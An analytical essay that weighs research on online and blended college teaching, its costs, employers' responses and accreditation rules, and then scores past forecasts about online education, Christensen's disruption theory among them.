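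The best evidence for blended teaching is *Interactive Learning Online at Public Universities* (Bowen, Chingos and colleagues, 2012), which randomly assigned 605 students at six public universities to an ordinary statistics course or a blended one. Students in the blended course worked through an interactive course from Carnegie Mellon University that gave feedback as they answered questions, and met an instructor for one hour a week instead of three or four.

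About 80% of the blended students passed, compared with 76% of the others. The blended students also scored slightly higher on the final exam and on a standard test of statistics, where the effect was +0.05. None of these differences was statistically significant. The blended students spent about a quarter less time on the course in total, but they rated it somewhat lower and felt they had learned less.

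The instructors of the blended sections had a median of five years' teaching experience, compared with 20 in the ordinary sections, so better instructors do not explain the result. But the standard test was not very sensitive. Scores rose by only about five points over the term, and in most cases the test did not count towards the grade. A course would have had to be much worse than the ordinary one to produce a large gap. Bowen and colleagues tried to include three community colleges but could not, because of problems with the data and with keeping students in their assigned groups, so their result may not apply to the colleges where many of the least prepared students enrol.

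### Evidence from a large for-profit university

*Virtual Classrooms*, by Bettinger, Fox and colleagues, covered 750 courses, whereas randomised trials usually cover one. It included more than 230,000 students between 2009 and 2013 at a for-profit university that Brookings (2017) identified as DeVry University. Each course had online and classroom versions with the same syllabus, textbook and assignments.

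Students who choose an online course may differ from those who choose a classroom, so simply comparing their grades could mislead. A student's local campus offered a given course in person only in some terms, which affected the choice more for students who lived nearby. The researchers compared how the results of near and distant students changed between those terms to estimate the effect of taking the course online.

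Taking a course online lowered students' grades in that course by about a third of a standard deviation and in later courses by about an eighth. It also cut their chance of still being enrolled a year later by more than ten percentage points, from a base of 69%. Weaker students lost more than stronger ones. Pacific Standard's *Online Courses May Worsen Academic Outcomes, Especially for At-Risk Students* put the fall in grades at 0.44 points on a four-point scale and described it as a C instead of a B-minus, though a drop of that size from a B-minus is closer to a C-plus. The effect on enrolment is more worrying, because students who leave without a degree may still have loans to repay.

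These estimates apply to students who could have taken the course on campus. Someone who works during the day or lives far from any college may be choosing between an online course and no course.

### The West Point trial

The pandemic made a cleaner experiment possible in autumn 2020, when the US Military Academy at West Point needed to keep its classrooms less crowded. *Zooming to Class?* (Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 551 cadets in an economics course to online or classroom sections. Each of the 12 instructors taught both kinds, and software marked all the work. Earlier trials had depended on volunteers, but this one did not because the course was compulsory.

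Final grades were 0.215 standard deviations lower online, or about 1.7 percentage points. *Zooming to Class Slows Student Learning*, the researchers' account for general readers in Education Next, reports that grades were 0.27 standard deviations lower for the quarter of cadets with the weakest school records and 0.15 lower for those with above-average records. Online students also found it harder to concentrate and felt less connected to their instructors.

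The researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound for other colleges, because cadets are disciplined, live on campus and don't have jobs. That is plausible, but the effect could also be smaller elsewhere, because the instructors had little time to prepare and moved their usual classes onto video. Their classes also had only 12 to 18 students, so the cadets who moved online had more personal attention to lose than students in a large lecture hall. The trial is good evidence about emergency video classes but weaker evidence about courses designed for online study.

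### Why the studies give different answers

| Study | Students taught | Effect compared with a classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Means and colleagues, blended | Mostly adults and college students | +0.35 |
| Bowen and colleagues, blended | Statistics students at public universities | +0.05 |
| Means and colleagues, fully online | Mostly adults and college students | +0.05 |
| Figlio and colleagues, recorded lectures | Economics students at a selective university | About −0.15 |
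| Kofoed and colleagues, live video | West Point cadets | −0.215 |
| Bettinger and colleagues, fully online | For-profit university students | About −0.33 |

With a margin of 0.1, the claim that online courses teach as well as classroom courses holds for blended courses but is probably false for fully online ones, at least for students who could have gone to a classroom. The loss in learning was usually modest.

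A weekly class may explain much of the difference. It gives students a deadline and someone to ask for help, while a student with only recordings can put off watching them until the exam. Figlio and colleagues suggested that procrastination might explain their results for weaker students, but did not test this. Procrastination can't explain the cadets' trouble concentrating, because they had to attend their video classes at fixed times.

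Several studies suggest that weaker students lose more from online courses, though no single trial proves it. In the microeconomics trial, the gap was 4.1 points for weaker students and 1.2 for stronger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern is much more believable because Bettinger and colleagues also found it in a far larger group, as did the West Point researchers. It also fits the trial at San Jose State, where the amount of work students did was the best predictor of passing. Bowen and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for weaker students in the blended course, so keeping even one class a week may be enough to help them.

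Gates had allowed for some of this. In Chacksfield's version of the speech, Gates said "the self-motivated learner" would be on the web. That condition makes his claim more accurate but limits it to far fewer students.

### Whether online teaching costs less

Cost is what a college spends to teach a student, and price is what the student pays. A forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other, because a college that saves money does not have to lower its tuition.

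Bowen and colleagues worked with three campuses to simulate how much their blended course would save on staffing three to five years ahead, after the expense of setting it up. In the simulation, the course cut spending on instructors' pay by 36% to 57% compared with teaching in sections of about 40 students, and by 19% compared with one large lecture and small discussion groups. Much of the saving came from replacing professors' time with that of part-time instructors, which a college can do without any software. The blended course also needed at least two-thirds less classroom time. The researchers called these figures highly speculative, and left out the extra cost of technical support.

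Savings of this size would not bring tuition close to $2,000. If instructors' pay made up 30% of a college's spending and the college achieved the same savings in every course, its total spending would fall by 6% (0.19 × 30%) to 17% (0.57 × 30%). Gates's figure required a fall of 99%. Even if teaching cost nothing, the college would still pay for advisers, administrators, buildings and research.

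Fully online courses could save more if one instructor taught thousands of students, as Noam had imagined in 1995. Colleges seldom taught for-credit courses that way. Online and classroom sections at DeVry were about the same size. *The effects of class size in online college courses* (Bettinger, Doss and colleagues, 2017) reported an average of 31 students in regular online classes. The West Point sections were smaller still. These colleges saved on classrooms, but they needed about as many instructors as before.

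### What students paid

Deming, Goldin, Katz and Yuchtman (2015), in *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?*, found some evidence of lower prices in federal data. Colleges with a larger share of online students charged less, and the price of full-time online undergraduate study fell between 2006 and 2013, both after inflation and relative to other colleges. This supports the forecasters' prediction that prices would fall. But online study was concentrated in for-profit chains and less selective public colleges, which differ from other colleges in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lower price was due to the technology. The researchers thought the effect on quality was still uncertain.

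Online students often paid no less than on-campus students at the same college. For their *Distance Education Price and Cost Report*, Poulin and Straut (2017) surveyed people who worked in distance education. Most said their college charged both groups the same tuition, and just over half said online students paid more once fees were included.

Some universities do charge less for online degrees. The University of Florida charges state residents about $129 per credit for its online bachelor's degrees and about $213 on campus, a discount of 39%. State law requires part of that discount by capping online tuition at 75% of the campus rate.

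### Where the savings went

Brookings' *First Do No Harm* argued that universities could use savings from blended courses to restrain tuition, but they could also keep the money. Bowen and colleagues noted in 2012 that many colleges saw online education as a source of revenue. A college with that aim has little reason to charge less for online courses than for those on campus.

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the University of Southern California charged $115,000 for an online master's degree in social work, the same as for the campus version. The university passed about 60% of the tuition to its contractor, 2U. Federal rules forbid colleges to pay recruiters for each student they enrol, but guidance from 2011 allowed colleges to share tuition with companies that provided recruitment along with other services.

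Contractors then spent heavily on recruiting students. In several years 2U spent roughly half of its revenue on marketing and sales. If it spent the same share of its income from the social work degree, about $35,000 of each student's tuition paid for recruitment. The internet made courses cheaper to deliver, but it also lets a student in a distant state choose among hundreds of programmes. Colleges therefore have to advertise against one another, which has made students more expensive to recruit.

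Federal loans made high prices easier to sustain. From 2006, graduate students could borrow the full cost of their programme from the government. *PLUS or Minus?* (Black, Turner and Denning, 2023) found that the change raised the price of graduate programmes without bringing in more students overall. The study covered graduate education in general, not only online degrees. The social work graduates with federal loans had borrowed a median of $112,000, and half were earning $52,000 or less two years after finishing.

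Congress ended this kind of lending for new borrowers in July 2026 and limited most master's students to $100,000 of federal loans in total, so most new students can no longer pay for a $115,000 degree with federal loans alone. If the most expensive online degrees now become cheaper while other prices hold steady, that will be further evidence that their price depended on loans rather than the cost of teaching.

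### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

Georgia Tech, a highly ranked public university, came closest to fulfilling the forecast. In January 2014 it opened an online master's degree in computer science with Udacity and $2 million from AT&T. The whole degree cost about $7,000, or about 16% of the roughly $45,000 that students from other states paid on campus. Gates had in mind 1%, which would have been about $450, but a reduction of 84% is still far larger than most colleges have offered.

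The programme began with about 380 students and had more than 10,000 enrolled by its tenth anniversary. At that size, producing a course costs little per student. A $300,000 course, for example, would cost $1,000 per student if 300 took it and $30 if 10,000 did. Georgia Tech still had to pay people to mark work and answer questions, which helps explain why the price did not fall further.

*Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) tested whether these students would otherwise have enrolled somewhere else. Georgia Tech could not take everyone who applied for the first class, so admissions staff made immediate offers in order of undergraduate grades, stopping at an average of 3.26 out of 4. Applicants just above and just below that cutoff were very similar, so the researchers could compare what happened to them.

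Applicants just above the line were much more likely to enrol in a degree programme of any kind, because few of those just below it went elsewhere. The online degree therefore mostly attracted new students rather than taking them from other universities. The typical applicant was a mid-career American, about ten years older than the typical campus applicant. The researchers estimated that this one programme would raise the number of Americans earning a master's degree in computer science by about 7% a year.

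Georgia Tech's students already had bachelor's degrees, usually had jobs, and had good enough grades to get into a demanding programme. They resembled Gates's self-motivated learners and were very different from the students who struggled at DeVry and San Jose State. Computer science is also easier to teach cheaply to large numbers of students, because software can mark much of the work. The programme's success is strong evidence that a respected university can sell a degree at a fraction of the usual price, but weak evidence that an 18-year-old who found school difficult would do well in a similar course.

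A cheap online degree can also replace a campus one. The University of Illinois began offering an online master's in business administration for about $22,000 in 2016. In 2019 it announced that it would close its own campus programmes for the same degree, and it kept the students by teaching them online.

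## Finding which step of the predicted chain failed

The boldest forecasts were that online teaching would work, students would prefer it, and employers would accept its graduates, and that the old colleges would then lose income and close. Most of those colleges are still open, so at least one of these steps did not happen. Identifying which step failed shows what forecasters misjudged, such as how employers or colleges would respond.

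### Why a chain of likely steps can be unlikely

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 gave each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier steps had already happened. These numbers are invented. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The forecaster would expect each step to follow from the last, but should still give the whole chain only a one in three chance of happening. This is easy to miss because extra steps often make a story more convincing.

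Multiplying is correct here because each 80% already assumes the earlier steps. It can be badly wrong when someone estimates each step separately, because the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that online teaching turns out to be excellent. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it does not, each has a 35% chance. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of the whole chain is

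0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ = 0.58

One step happening can also make another less likely. If students take online courses from the colleges they would have attended anyway, the popularity of online study makes those colleges less likely to lose income. The true probability of the whole chain could then be well below 33%.

A sceptic can easily abuse this arithmetic by splitting a prediction into more steps until almost any outcome looks unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, give only 11%. The result is also only the chance that colleges close for the predicted reason, and they might close for another, such as a shortage of 18-year-olds.

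### Whether employers accepted online degrees

The first two steps partly happened. Students learned somewhat less in fully online courses than in classrooms, and about a quarter of students now study entirely online. The best early evidence on employers comes from *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues, 2014). The researchers sent 10,492 invented résumés to real job advertisements in five large metropolitan areas, using work histories from real job seekers. They assigned the college on each résumé at random, so any large difference in callbacks had to come from the college's name.

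For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, applicants from large online for-profit colleges received 22% fewer callbacks than those from unselective public universities. Adjusted for differences between vacancies, the callback rates were about 6.3% and 8.5%.

The experiment could not separate the effect of a degree being online from the effect of it being for-profit. The researchers did not label any degree as online on the résumés, and relied on employers to recognise names such as the University of Phoenix. Graduates of local for-profit colleges with ordinary classrooms did better than the online graduates, at 7.8%, but the difference could have been due to chance.

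Employers seem to rely on the college's name when they have no better evidence of skill. For health jobs that did not require a certificate, applicants with one from a for-profit college received 57% fewer callbacks than those with one from a public college. When the job required a certificate, and usually a licence too, callbacks did not differ significantly. This pattern fits Caplan's view of degrees as signals, but the experiment can't show whether employers doubted the teaching at for-profit colleges or the students who chose them.

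Lennon (2021), in *How Do Online Degrees Affect Labor Market Prospects?*, isolated the effect of studying online by using fictitious résumés that listed established universities and stating on some that the degree was online. Across 1,891 applications, résumés with in-person degrees received nearly twice as many callbacks. But real applicants rarely mention how they studied, so the penalty applies mostly to those who do.

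Both experiments used recent graduates, whereas many online students are in their thirties. *The Labor Market Outcomes of Adult Learners with Online Bachelor's Degrees* (Greer, 2023) reported a pilot in which the applicants had 14 years of work experience. Those from online colleges got 31 callbacks from 196 vacancies, and the others got 29. With so few callbacks, the pilot could have missed a real gap of several percentage points in either direction.

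The newest evidence is Ithaka S+R's *Examining Employers’ Perceptions of Online Credentials*. In December 2025, 543 people who hire staff each saw 12 pairs of imaginary candidates and chose one from each pair. An online degree lowered a candidate's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, while two years of relevant experience raised it by 21.4. People hiring in business, health and education showed no penalty for online degrees, while the penalty in other industries was 3.9 points. These choices had no consequences, so they are weaker evidence than real callbacks.

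| Experiment | Online graduates chosen | Comparison group chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Deming and colleagues, business jobs, 2014 | 6.3% (for-profit) | 8.5% (public) |
| Lennon, 2015–17 | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Greer, pilot, 2023 | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| Ithaka S+R, imaginary candidates, 2025 | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The penalty may have shrunk, but the experiments' methods differ too much to prove it. All four tested degrees, and none tested whether employers would accept credentials from new providers outside the accredited system, which the boldest forecasts depended on.

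The résumé convention gives established universities an advantage. Someone who studies online at a well-known campus university can send the same résumé as a classmate who lived there, but employers can tell from the name of an online-only college how its graduates studied.

### The limit on distance study

Federal rules also kept newcomers out. In 1992 Congress tried to stop correspondence schools from collecting student aid for poor courses by cutting off aid to any college that taught more than half of its courses by correspondence or had half or more of its students in such courses. Kuenzi, Skinner and Smole (2005), in *Distance Education and Title IV of the Higher Education Act*, explain that this also applied to online colleges, because the law treated "telecommunications" courses as correspondence courses if the two together made up at least half of a college's courses.

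A college could offer online degrees under this rule, but it would lose its federal aid if it specialised in them. Forecasters in the late 1990s who expected virtual universities to spread quickly across the country therefore assumed, usually without saying so, either that Congress would change the law or that students would manage without federal aid.

Congress did relax the limit on online courses, in stages. New America's *After Intervention* describes a trial that began in 1999 and exempted 15 institutions. Enrolment in the trial grew from under 8,000 to more than 63,000 in about five years, and Congress removed the limit for online courses in February 2006. *The Competitive Effects of Online Education* (Deming, Lovenheim and Patterson, 2019) estimates that colleges specialising in online degrees grew from 1.75% of American enrolment in 2006 to 4.5% in 2010.

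Accreditation remained a barrier because it is hard to build a record worth accrediting without students on federal aid. Some investors avoided this by buying a college that was already accredited. In 2005 Bridgepoint Education bought a Catholic college in Iowa with a few hundred students and renamed it Ashford University. Within about six years Ashford had more than 70,000 students, nearly all online.

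Accreditors can also restrict established colleges. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that the American Bar Association limited how many hours of online courses an accredited law school could offer.

In 2008 Congress added a requirement that online programmes include "regular and substantive" interaction between students and instructors to qualify for student aid. This protects students from paying for recordings alone. It also excludes the cheapest model, the MOOC without a live instructor, from the main source of public money for students.

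### How the for-profit colleges rose and fell

For-profit colleges gained most from the change in 2006. New America reports that the University of Phoenix had grown from fewer than 27,000 students in 1994 to more than 225,000 a decade later. By the start of the 2008–09 school year, 11 for-profit companies had 435,000 students in fully online programmes. The sector accounted for 42% of the growth in college enrolment between 2002 and 2012, according to the résumé study by Deming and colleagues.

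This growth depended on federal money. For-profit colleges had to earn at least 10% of their revenue from other sources, which the Congressional Research Service (2007) calls the 90/10 rule. In 2011–12, the colleges eligible for federal student aid received about 76% of their revenue from it. Their students paid about 80% more in net tuition than students at public four-year universities, and the sector accounted for about half of all federal loan defaults.

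Regulators then tightened the rules. In July 2011 the Department of Education withdrew 12 exceptions, introduced in 2002, to the 1992 ban on paying recruiters per student. From 2015, under a separate rule, career programmes could lose aid if their graduates had large loan payments compared with their earnings. This rule covered nearly all programmes at for-profit colleges but few degrees elsewhere. The department repealed it in 2019 before any programme had lost aid under it, although some colleges had already dropped programmes that were likely to fail its test.

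These rules can't be the whole explanation, because for-profit enrolment peaked in 2010, before either change took effect. Senate investigators and journalists were already publicising high-pressure recruiting, and as the economy recovered from the recession, more adults could find work instead of studying. But regulators could put a weak company out of business. In August 2016 the department barred ITT Technical Institute from enrolling new students with federal aid, and ITT closed all its campuses within two weeks.

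### Why most old colleges kept their income

If the limit on distance study had been the only thing protecting old colleges, they should have suffered badly after 2006. *The Competitive Effects of Online Education* tested this. Because online degrees became available everywhere at once, the study compared areas where one or two colleges had dominated with areas where students already had many choices. Online competitors should do the most damage to a college that had been the only one in its area.

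The measure of dominance was the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each college's share of local students. The index is 1 if one college has every student and 0.25 if four colleges have equal shares. In areas where the index was one standard deviation higher, campus colleges lost an extra 2% of their enrolment after 2006.

Private colleges lost students and resources. Public colleges lost few students but spent more on teaching, perhaps to keep their students. Tuition at private four-year colleges rose, contrary to what the researchers expected. The measured loss is far too small to close half the colleges in the country, although the method would miss any loss that hit all areas equally.

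The prediction therefore failed mainly at the step from students studying online to colleges losing income. Most old colleges were soon selling online courses themselves, whereas forecasters had imagined students leaving them for new online colleges. The old colleges already had accreditation, federal aid and names that employers knew. They could hire contractors such as 2U to supply marketing and software, and teach online with roughly the same staff and the same kind of course.

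Nonprofit and public universities also took over much of the market that the for-profits had built. Southern New Hampshire University, founded in 1932, ran its online programmes as a separate division alongside a small campus. It and Western Governors each taught more than 300,000 students over the 2024–25 year, according to On EdTech's *2024-25 IPEDS 12-month Data*. No American institution had been that large since Phoenix in the mid-2010s. Arizona State and Texas A&M had the next-largest fully online enrolments in autumn 2023.

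Some public universities acquired for-profit ones. Purdue University took over Kaplan University in 2018, and the University of Arizona took over Ashford in 2020. In about 15 years, Ashford had gone from a small Catholic college to a huge for-profit one and then to part of a state university's online operation.

For-profits still have a large share of the national market. NC-SARA's *Institutions with 500+ Out-of-State Exclusively Distance Education Enrollments* (2024) covers 59 colleges that recruit heavily across state lines. Counting only the states where each college had at least 500 fully online students, private nonprofits enrolled about half of these students in autumn 2023, for-profits 39% and public universities 12%.

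An established university's online programmes can also compete with its own campus for students. On EdTech's *Online Growth Is Not Always Institutional Growth* reports that fully online programmes supplied most of the recent growth in graduate students at the University of Illinois. At the Lone Star College System in Texas, online enrolment rose while campus enrolment fell. When students move online, a college has less use for its dormitories and car parks but still collects their tuition.

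### Why Kodak and newspapers seemed like good comparisons

Many forecasters reasoned from other industries. Lucas, in *Can the Current Model of Higher Education Survive MOOCs and Online Learning?*, compared American colleges with Kodak, Blockbuster and the bookseller Borders. All three companies had famous names, expensive buildings and managers who doubted that new technology threatened them. People had used film for almost a century before they quickly abandoned it, which was a useful warning that a long history does not guarantee survival.

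Newspapers seemed an even closer parallel to universities, because they also sold a bundle. Classified advertisements had paid for reporting, and websites took the advertisements without doing any reporting. A company that taught only large introductory courses might similarly take the income that universities used to pay for small classes and research.

But people chose these companies as examples because they had failed, which is the same selection bias that makes lists of foolish predictions misleading. Disney was also an established company facing a new technology, and it worked with the computer-animation studio Pixar and then bought it. Colleges differ from the failed companies because they grant a credential, which a student loses by leaving for cheaper lectures. People who switched to digital photographs gave up nothing similar, and neither did advertisers who left newspapers that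 were losing readers.

Even the Kodak story is partly a myth, because Kodak's rival Fujifilm earned little from the digital cameras that are supposed to have saved it. Fujifilm prospered by using its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings and cosmetics.

Lucas also warned colleges that if they did nothing for two years, they would probably fall too far behind ever to catch up. Purdue entered the mass market through an acquisition about five years after the MOOC boom, so at least one university had much more time than Lucas predicted.

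### Testing the theory of disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen meant his theory of disruptive innovation to explain why established companies fail. He argued that they could respond to a cheaper, cruder rival but don't, because the new product at first earns too little and appeals to customers they aren't trying to reach.

In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this on 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. They interviewed and surveyed 79 experts on the industries, and mentioned disruption only at the end of each conversation to avoid influencing the answers. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives the counts.

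| Element of the theory | Cases with it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| The firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| The firms floundered because of the newcomer | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The count in the last row is low partly because a case had to have all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, about four cases would have all of them by chance. At most 17 could have had all four, because so few had the second. Digitopoly called this a very literal reading of the theory and urged caution about the conclusion. The results give more support to a milder reading, that newcomers often hurt firms that could have responded.

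Still, these cases should have fitted the theory unusually well, because Christensen and his co-author had picked them to illustrate it. Some of Christensen's forecasts had also failed. For example, he expected ultrasound to displace other kinds of medical imaging, but it remained a specialised tool.

Education fits the second condition particularly badly. One expert asked what it would mean for education to be "too effective". Christensen could answer that colleges overshoot in other ways, by offering research, sports and comfortable buildings that many students don't want to pay for. That is plausible for working adults, but much less so for 18-year-olds who choose a campus partly for those things.

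The historian Jill Lepore had attacked the theory in The New Yorker in 2014. In a passage quoted by e-Literate, she said the theory rested on "handpicked case studies" and argued that it did not meet the conditions for historical proof. She also objected that its supporters could explain any result afterwards, by saying that an old firm that failed had been disrupted and one that survived had not been disrupted yet.

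Christensen replied that his later books had answered her criticisms of the first one. He agreed that people misused the word "disruption", and said in an interview that they would "twist it, and use it to justify whatever they wanted to do". He had argued earlier that statistical tests were too blunt to detect disruption and that detailed case studies supported the theory. King and Baatartogtokh responded by going through his cases one by one.

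### Whether adoption by old universities refutes the theory

Online study spread through existing colleges, which counts against the theory's central claim that established organisations fail to respond. Most public colleges were already teaching at a distance in 2001, well before for-profit enrolment peaked. Christensen and his colleagues did expect traditional universities to add online courses without otherwise changing, as most did. But they also expected these universities to lose out to cheaper competitors, which mostly did not happen.

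The largest winners fit the theory better. Western Governors was a new institution with a new way of charging tuition, and Southern New Hampshire followed Christensen's advice to set up a separate division. But NYU Online and Fathom were also separate ventures, and both closed within a few years, so separation was a much riskier strategy than it seems from Southern New Hampshire alone.

Horn also blamed easy federal aid, which he said had "gummed up the disruption" by discouraging for-profit colleges from cutting their costs. He is probably right about what happened, since the theory requires a cheap newcomer, not one that charges more than the local public university. But the aid system was decades old when he and Christensen made their forecasts, so they could have predicted that disruption would stall unless Congress changed how it paid for college. Had they done so, the slow pace since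 then would have counted in their favour.

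## Comparing the accurate forecasts with the inflated ones

The table lists 16 forecasts whose results are known or nearly known. They come from believers and sceptics and cover periods of a few months to 30 years. "Stood to gain" means the forecaster would have profited if people had believed the forecast.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Prediction | Number? | Stood to gain? | Base rate or trend? | Result |
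|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drucker, 1997 | 30 | Survival: big campuses become relics | Date only | Not clearly | No | Failing, due 2027 |
| IDC, about 1999 | 3 | Use: 2.2 million distance students | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 37% too high, if it meant online students |
| U21Global, 2000 | 11 | Provider: 500,000 students | Yes | Yes | No | On course for about 1% |
| Heeger, 2000 | No date | Use: online study mainstream in every university | No | Yes | No | Roughly right |
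| Colleges, 2004 | Under 1 | Use: 2.63 million online students | Yes | Not clearly | Unclear | 13% too high |
| Pew and Elon survey, 2004 | 10 | Use: a majority take some classes online | Yes | Not clearly | No | Six years early |
| Ambient Insight, 2009 | 5 | Use: 22.2 million online students | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Nearly 4 times the actual figure |
| Miller, 2009 | 11 | Provider: for-profits teach 15% of students | Yes | Yes | No | Share fell to 5.3% |
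| Gates, 2010 | No date | Price: a $200,000 education for $2,000 | Yes | Not clearly | No | Not met so far |
| Christensen and colleagues, 2011 | 3 | Use: half of students online | Yes | Not clearly | Trend | 22 points too high |
| Caplan, 2011 | 8 | Survival: four-year enrolment rate holds up | Yes | Only if right | Latest figure | Right |
| Kelly, 2011 | 9 | Provider: few for-profits survive | Date only | No | No | Roughly right, but overstated |
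| Thrun, 2012 | 10 | Provider: job applicants tout Udacity degrees | Date only | Yes | No | Failed |
| Academic leaders, 2013 | 5 | Use: a majority of students online | Yes | Not clearly | Latest figure | At least 15 points too high |
| Christensen and Horn, 2013 | 10–15 | Survival: bottom quarter of every tier gone | Yes | Not clearly | No | Far behind, due 2028 |
| Kelchen, 2018 | 10 | Survival: closures rise only slightly | No | Not clearly | Base rate | Rate nearly doubled |

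Eleven of the 16 forecasters expected too much change. Four were roughly right, and Kelchen expected too little. None gave a numerical probability, so the table can't show whether they were calibrated.

### Errors of direction, date and size

A forecast can be wrong about the direction, timing or size of a change. Few of these forecasters got the direction wrong. Miller expected the for-profits' share to double, but it shrank. Drucker expected the biggest campuses to disappear, but they multiplied. All seven forecasts about the use of online courses got the direction right.

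Errors of date and size are harder to tell apart, because a forecast that is merely early also looks too large on its deadline. It helps to work out how long the predicted level would take to arrive at the actual pace:

Years late = (predicted level − actual level) / change per year

The 2004 survey and Christensen and colleagues both expected about half of students to be online in 2014. The actual share for colleges was 28.3%, and before the pandemic it was growing by about 1.56 points a year:

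(50 − 28.3) / 1.56 = 14 years

The pandemic cut the delay to six years. With or without the pandemic, these can reasonably be called errors of timing, because the share was rising toward half.

Horn (2024) made a similar case for the closure forecast in *Will 25 percent of colleges consolidate?*, writing that it was "directionally correct" but would need about 20 years. The figures support him much less well. The forecast required about 825 public and nonprofit colleges to disappear. About 170 have closed, and a generous allowance for mergers might add 100. At 20 closures and mergers a year, the other 555 would take until about 2054. The forecast overstated the size of the change, and its direction was easy to get right because a few colleges close every year.

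Most of the errors in the table are overestimates, which is unusual. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to predict too late a date for an event as too early a one. Forecasters of online education may have been unusually optimistic about the speed of change. But the forecasts in the table became well known partly because they promised upheaval, and such forecasts can hardly underestimate change.

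### Financial interest

Five of the six forecasters who clearly stood to gain expected too much change, as did six of the other ten. This pattern is weak, and it depends on how we classify Christensen and Horn, who had founded an institute to promote their theory. If we count their two forecasts among those by people who stood to gain, seven of those eight forecasts were inflated, compared with four of the other eight. Even a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

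Heeger is the best example of a forecaster who had a strong reason to exaggerate the market but didn't. He ran a university with many online students, and he gave one of the most sensible forecasts of the period. The academic leaders of 2013 had much less to gain from exaggerating, but their forecasts were still far too high.

Financial interests may have affected the size of the errors more than their frequency. The two largest numerical errors came from U21Global, which needed investors, and Ambient Insight, which sold market research. Forecasters can also benefit from attention. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert forecasts since the 1980s, told Knowledge at Wharton that broadcasters prefer a confident guest with a dramatic story to one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

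Caplan also had a financial incentive, but he would be paid only if his forecast was right, whereas the seller of a report is paid before anyone can check it.

### How far ahead they looked

The short-range forecasts in the table were too high at least as often as the long-range ones, although distant events should be harder to predict. Four of the five forecasts that looked five years ahead or less were too high, compared with six of the nine that looked further ahead.

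The comparison is misleading because the short and long forecasts were about different things. When the same people forecast the same quantity, as with U21Global's targets and the government's enrolment projections, the long-range forecasts missed by far more than the short-range ones. Fye and colleagues also found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Of the nine features they examined, only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference.

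As the time horizon lengthens, accuracy falls faster on some subjects than on others. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for weapons, but forecasters on both subjects beat a rule that used the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

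The researchers chose events that happen to between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, so that the questions were neither too easy nor impossibly hard. College closures would qualify, since about 7% of private nonprofit four-year colleges closed between 1996 and 2023. It was therefore reasonable to try to forecast such closures 15 years ahead.

### Starting from past figures

A base rate would have helped Christensen and Horn most. If a college has the same chance f of disappearing each year, its chance of disappearing within 15 years is

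1 − (1 − f)¹⁵

For the forecast total to reach 25%, the annual rate f must be about 1.9%. According to Moody's, closures and mergers together ran at about 0.33% a year over the previous decade. The forecast could therefore be right only if the rate rose almost sixfold at once and stayed there, which the original wording doesn't indicate.

Kelchen started from the record of closures, and his forecast was too low because the closure rate then rose. His error was still far smaller than those of the inflated forecasts. Christensen and colleagues started from a real trend in 2011 and overshot by 22 points, so using past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

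A good forecasting method can give bad results if its starting figures are wrong. Luu gives an example in *Futurist predictions* from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological progress. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and he expected the gain to exceed a full year within a decade. By Luu's figures, it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Ambient Insight made the same kind of mistake when it started from about twice as many online students as the main survey found.

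Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall and were best at predicting when an event would happen, though experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The forecasts of online study fit this pattern well, since the experts correctly predicted that it would spread but were poor at predicting when.

### Argument by analogy

Drucker compared the internet to the printed book, and Christensen and Horn compared online courses to steamships. All three expected more change than occurred. The printed book and the steamship, like the fall of Kodak, are cases in which a new technology replaced the old way of doing things. A base rate would also include the cases in which the old way survived.

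Analogies can't be the main explanation for the inflated forecasts. Zupan, who offered Christensen the $1 million bet, also used one, to earlier forecasts about radio and television, and the evidence so far strongly favors his side. His comparison was better because it came from the same industry and involved a similar promise. U21Global and Ambient Insight made enormous errors without any famous analogy that we know of.

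### Knowledge of technology and knowledge of universities

Gates and Thrun knew a great deal about software, but both were wrong about colleges. Luu admires the memos that Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. The executives predicted, for example, that the web browser would become a platform for other programs and might matter more than any operating system. Luu attributes their foresight to a detailed understanding of the subject. Gates apparently lacked that kind of understanding of what makes a degree expensive.

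Luu compares well-known futurists with other predictors and finds that the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially. By his scoring, Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, while the programmer Steve Yegge, writing about his own industry, was right 50% of the time. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but chose the successful predictors from memory, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

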